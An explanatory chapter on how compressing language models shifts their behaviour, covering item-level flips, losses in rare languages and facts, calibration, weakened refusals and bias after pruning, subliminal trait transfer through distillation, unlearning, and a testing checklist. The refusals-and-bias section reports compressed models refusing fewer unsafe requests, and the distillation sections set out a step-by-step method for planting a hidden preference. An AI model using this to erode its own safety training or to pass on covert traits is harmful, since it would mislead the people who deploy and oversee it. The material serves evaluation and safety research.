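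| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes that gained or lost more than the average (of 1,000) | Images whose usual answer changed (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The smaller counts should be discounted somewhat. The test for each class had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so about 50 classes would test positive by chance. Rounding the weights to 16 bits changed the usual answer for 2,019 images, even though accuracy stayed at 76.65 per cent. Only the counts for 70 and 90 per cent are well above these levels. Total accuracy stayed nearly steady, but a few classes did much worse, since the average loss among affected classes was much larger than the average gain.

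The images whose answers changed after pruning were already hard to classify. The full network got about 40 per cent of them right, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44 per cent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of them had no clear right answer.

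Accuracy on damaged photographs is better evidence of a real loss. At 90 per cent pruning, accuracy was 40 per cent lower than the full network's on images with one kind of speckled noise, but only 8 per cent lower on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a full network uses most of its capacity on unusual examples.

### Answers that change in both directions

Suppose a language model and its pruned copy each answer 800 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Both score 80 per cent. A question-by-question comparison could still look like this:

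| | Pruned copy right | Pruned copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Parent wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The copy fails on 7.5 per cent of the questions the parent got right. Suppose that 100 of the questions are in Swahili, that the parent got 70 of those right, and that 40 of the 60 losses and none of the gains are in Swahili. Accuracy in Swahili then drops from 70 to 30 per cent. On the other 900 questions it rises from 81 to 86 per cent, and overall accuracy doesn't change.

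Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. Compression can repair about as many answers as it spoils, even though three of the options in a four-option question are wrong, because models are less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's first choice led its second by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 5 per cent of the right answers and 13 per cent of the wrong ones, and roughly as many answers were repaired as spoiled. When Dutta and colleagues dropped layers from Llama 2 13B or pruned it with Wanda, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

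In the larger models, more flips went with worse written answers in a two-turn conversation test, although flips don't prove that users will notice a difference. Rounding lowered Llama 2 70B's score on the second turn by up to 10 per cent.

A compressed model often gets different questions right than the original does, even when their accuracy is identical. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a test. The two had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, and in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

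Item-by-item results also show how precise the total is. With 12 per cent of answers changed, the standard error of the difference in the example is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 percentage points, and a 90 per cent interval runs from −1.8 to +1.8. To show that two models differ by less than a margin m, Singh plans the number of questions as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

where p is the share of answers that change. For p = 0.12 and a margin of 2 points, that is 1,855 questions. Singh describes this as enough for an 80 per cent chance of passing if the models are truly equal. The test can fail in either direction, however, which lowers the chance to about 60 per cent. Getting to 80 takes 1.282 in place of 0.842, or about 2,570 questions.

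### Facts and reasoning

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) distinguished a model's recall of what it learned in training from its ability to work out answers using its prompt. They pruned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT and tested how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5%.

| Task | Weights that could go |
|---|---|
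| Answer trivia from memory | 30–40% |
| Answer with a supporting passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Models that were smaller from the start showed the same pattern, as one would expect if the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. A developer can make up for some of the loss by supplying documents with the question.

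*UniComp* (2026) seems to find that pruning harms reasoning more than knowledge. After pruning with Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84 per cent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. However, the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruned models can pick out correct answers that they can no longer produce.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) found large losses when models had to write the answers. It tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. After even mild compression, such as removing 30 per cent of the weights with Wanda or 5 per cent of the layers, the models got wrong 22 to 35 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

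With 5 per cent of the layers removed, models lost 38 to 40 per cent of their correct answers about famous and moderately famous subjects, but only 19 per cent of those about obscure ones. They were still more accurate on the famous subjects, and the order was less consistent on a second set of questions. Hooker's result for rare images therefore doesn't apply straightforwardly to rare facts, and a developer has to test both common and rare facts.

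Long reasoning is more easily damaged, as it was when researchers removed whole layers. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reports that two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, came close to R1's accuracy before pruning but became unusable after losing half their weights. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that rounding weights to 8 bits barely harms reasoning, while rounding to 4 bits noticeably harms performance on complex tasks.

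A network can get a high partial score and still fail the task completely. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), a small network built to solve mazes got 99.5 per cent of the cells right and solved 87 per cent of the mazes. With a quarter of its weights removed, it got 86 per cent of the cells right and solved no mazes. A distilled student with an eighth of the parameters got 87 per cent of the cells right and also solved none. Such similar scores from two very different networks suggest that a network may get about 86 per cent of the cells right by leaving most of the maze unchanged.

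### Long texts, other languages and confidence

The measured effect of pruning on long texts depends on the test. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) pruned an eighth of Llama 3.1 8B's components with a version of Wanda, and the model's score for summarising long reports fell from 0.302 to 0.191. With a method designed around attention, the score fell only to 0.237. *GatePrune* (2025) removed four attention layers from the same model. Perplexity on whole books rose by 0.58 with 4,000 tokens of context and by 0.56 with 64,000, so by this measure the removal did no more harm with longer context. But perplexity averages over every token, and a model can predict most tokens from nearby text. Finding one fact in a long document may depend on very few tokens, so perplexity could miss a loss of that ability.

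Losses can differ greatly between languages. *The Benchmark Illusion* removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, and accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *M-Wanda* (2025) tested 15 languages and found the largest losses in those with little training text, especially when more than 50 per cent of the weights were removed.

The calibration text is part of the cause. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored layers by block influence and found that the late layers looked less important when the calibration text was English than when it was Hindi, Marathi or Tamil. Mixing the languages doesn't reliably fix this. In a small Llama model, it improved results in Hindi and Marathi but made them much worse in Tamil.

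Removing experts may do less damage. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared English with other languages in 40 combinations of task and compressed model. The other languages lost significantly more than English in nine combinations. Eight of those nine involved the same task, writing descriptions of web domains, where the English versions couldn't fail by leaving a phrase untranslated.

A smaller model's confidence may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. In the study by Wu and colleagues, median confidence in answers that had become wrong stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 under mild and moderate compression. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers and found that the match between confidence and accuracy fluctuated even where accuracy held steady. This matters to any service that uses the probabilities. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) considers systems that return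 a list of labels long enough to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. A model that needs ten labels for this is less useful than one that needs eight, even if their first choices are equally accurate.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can be misleading. It often improved in Wu's most damaged models because their confidence and accuracy had both fallen to nearly zero.

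### Refusals and bias

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and pruning can undo some of this training. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The intact models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe requests, and the pruned ones refused 29 to 51 per cent. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. They did not judge whether the other replies were harmful, and some of those replies may have been too garbled to help anyone.

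After recovery training, an average score can hide the problem. The intact Qwen model in this study refused 97 per cent of unsafe requests, but also 51 per cent of harmless ones. After pruning and recovery training without safety examples, it refused 50 per cent of unsafe requests and 6 per cent of harmless ones. Averaging the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered gives 73 per cent for the intact model and 72 per cent for the pruned one, even though the pruned model lets through half of the unsafe requests and the intact model only 3 per cent.

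Changes in bias can also cancel out in an overall score. When Wu's team removed 15 per cent of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's preference for stereotyped readings of sentences about occupations rose by about 7 points for men and fell by about 9 for women, so the overall figure changed little.

Distillation can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this across several model families, though it trained only low-rank adapters and relied on automated judges. Training the student on refusals may not prevent the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the students became less safe. It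 suggests that the students amplified small weaknesses in the teacher and lost some of the effects of their own safety training.

Other studies report improvements. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, and its students learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights chosen for their role in harmful output. Refusals rose in models that had received safety training and fell in those that had not. Both methods were designed to change safety behaviour, so their success is little evidence of what happens when pruning is done only to save memory.

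### Traits that distillation passes on

A student may also learn behavior that nobody meant to teach it. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned tasks from teachers that treated risk differently. When an operational goal conflicted with human welfare, the student of a harm-accepting teacher accepted the danger to people, while the student of a harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passed on the teacher's mistakes disproportionately, and that this effect was stronger when the loss gave the teacher more weight.

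The oddest case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the procedure:

1. Instruct a model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
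4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal. It names cats more often than before.

According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. In its account, the instruction adds a roughly constant vector to the teacher's internal numbers. This slightly shifts which digits the teacher writes, and the student learns nearly the same vector to imitate them.

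Subliminal learning is real but fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait and the task, and one model hardly showed it. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. When they trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using adapters of rank 32, mentions of wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent. The figure was only 20 per cent when the system prompt named a different assistant from the one named in training, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of adapters.

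Cloud's most reliable results came from fine-tuned OpenAI models. OpenAI didn't disclose its fine-tuning method and no longer offers those models through its fine-tuning service, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the results also depended on adapters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a training method that reduces subliminal learning.

A small student with its own design and random starting weights is therefore at little risk from unrelated data. A pruned copy repaired with adapters still shares most of the parent's weights, so the developer should be careful if its teacher is a version of the parent that someone has since tuned for another purpose.

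### Knowledge that distillation leaves out

Starting from random weights can also be an advantage. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous capability, but a little fine-tuning usually restores it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They distilled the suppressed model into a new network of the same design with random weights. When they trained both networks on Korean again, the distilled one recovered the language much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a network that had never been trained on Korean.

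In another experiment, the original bilingual model was trained to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. The match was almost perfect, yet the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. Its weights evidently still held knowledge of the language that its outputs did not show.

The protection depends on how well the unlearning worked. In an arithmetic version, one method left the teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 7 per cent on those it was supposed to lose. Its student was less resistant to relearning than students of teachers that had unlearned more successfully. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the suppressed model's weights and repairing the model by distillation. At the strongest setting, this matched retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

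A pruned copy starts from the parent's weights, so it may keep abilities that the parent has but does not show. A student trained from random weights may miss useful abilities that the distillation text does not exercise.

### A checking procedure

1. **Measure the noise first.** Run the parent twice on the same questions, changing only things that shouldn't matter. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) varies the batch size and the order of the questions. Flips between the two runs are the background level.

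2. **Compare item by item.** Decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, then report the losses and gains separately. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance. Keep the scoring rule fixed as well: with one model, a different rule for extracting the final answer moved accuracy on GSM8K from 23 to 57 per cent without changing a word of the output.

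3. **Make the model write.** Include long answers, multi-step problems and, if the model will operate software, calls to tools. Removing 2 of 16 layers from Llama 3.2 1B left it unable to write a single correct tool call in the test by Dhoka and colleagues.

4. **Break the results down by group.** Test rare and common facts, every language the service will offer, and the groups of people it will affect. Each group needs enough questions of its own. With 50 questions and 12 per cent of answers changed, the standard error is about 5 points.

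5. **Repeat the safety tests after every removal and every round of recovery training.** Record refusals of unsafe and harmless requests as two numbers. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can keep its overall safety score and its style of refusing while becoming easier to trick, so include attempts to get round the refusals.

6. **Time it on the hardware it will run on.** Use realistic prompt lengths and numbers of simultaneous users, and record peak memory, including the cache. If the pruning left scattered zeros, check that the chip gains anything from them, which takes some minimum share of zeros according to *Systematic Evaluation of Optimization Techniques for Long-Context Language Models* (2025).

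7. **Fine-tune a copy.** Heavily overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune, and a pruned one may be too. Train the parent and the small model briefly on the same new task, then compare both the gain on that task and the losses elsewhere. Try more than one way of training. In three of Dhoka's four models, adapters on every layer kept more of the original ability than full training of the last three layers, and in the fourth the two were about equal. A trial of 300,000 tokens for each was enough to pick a good option.
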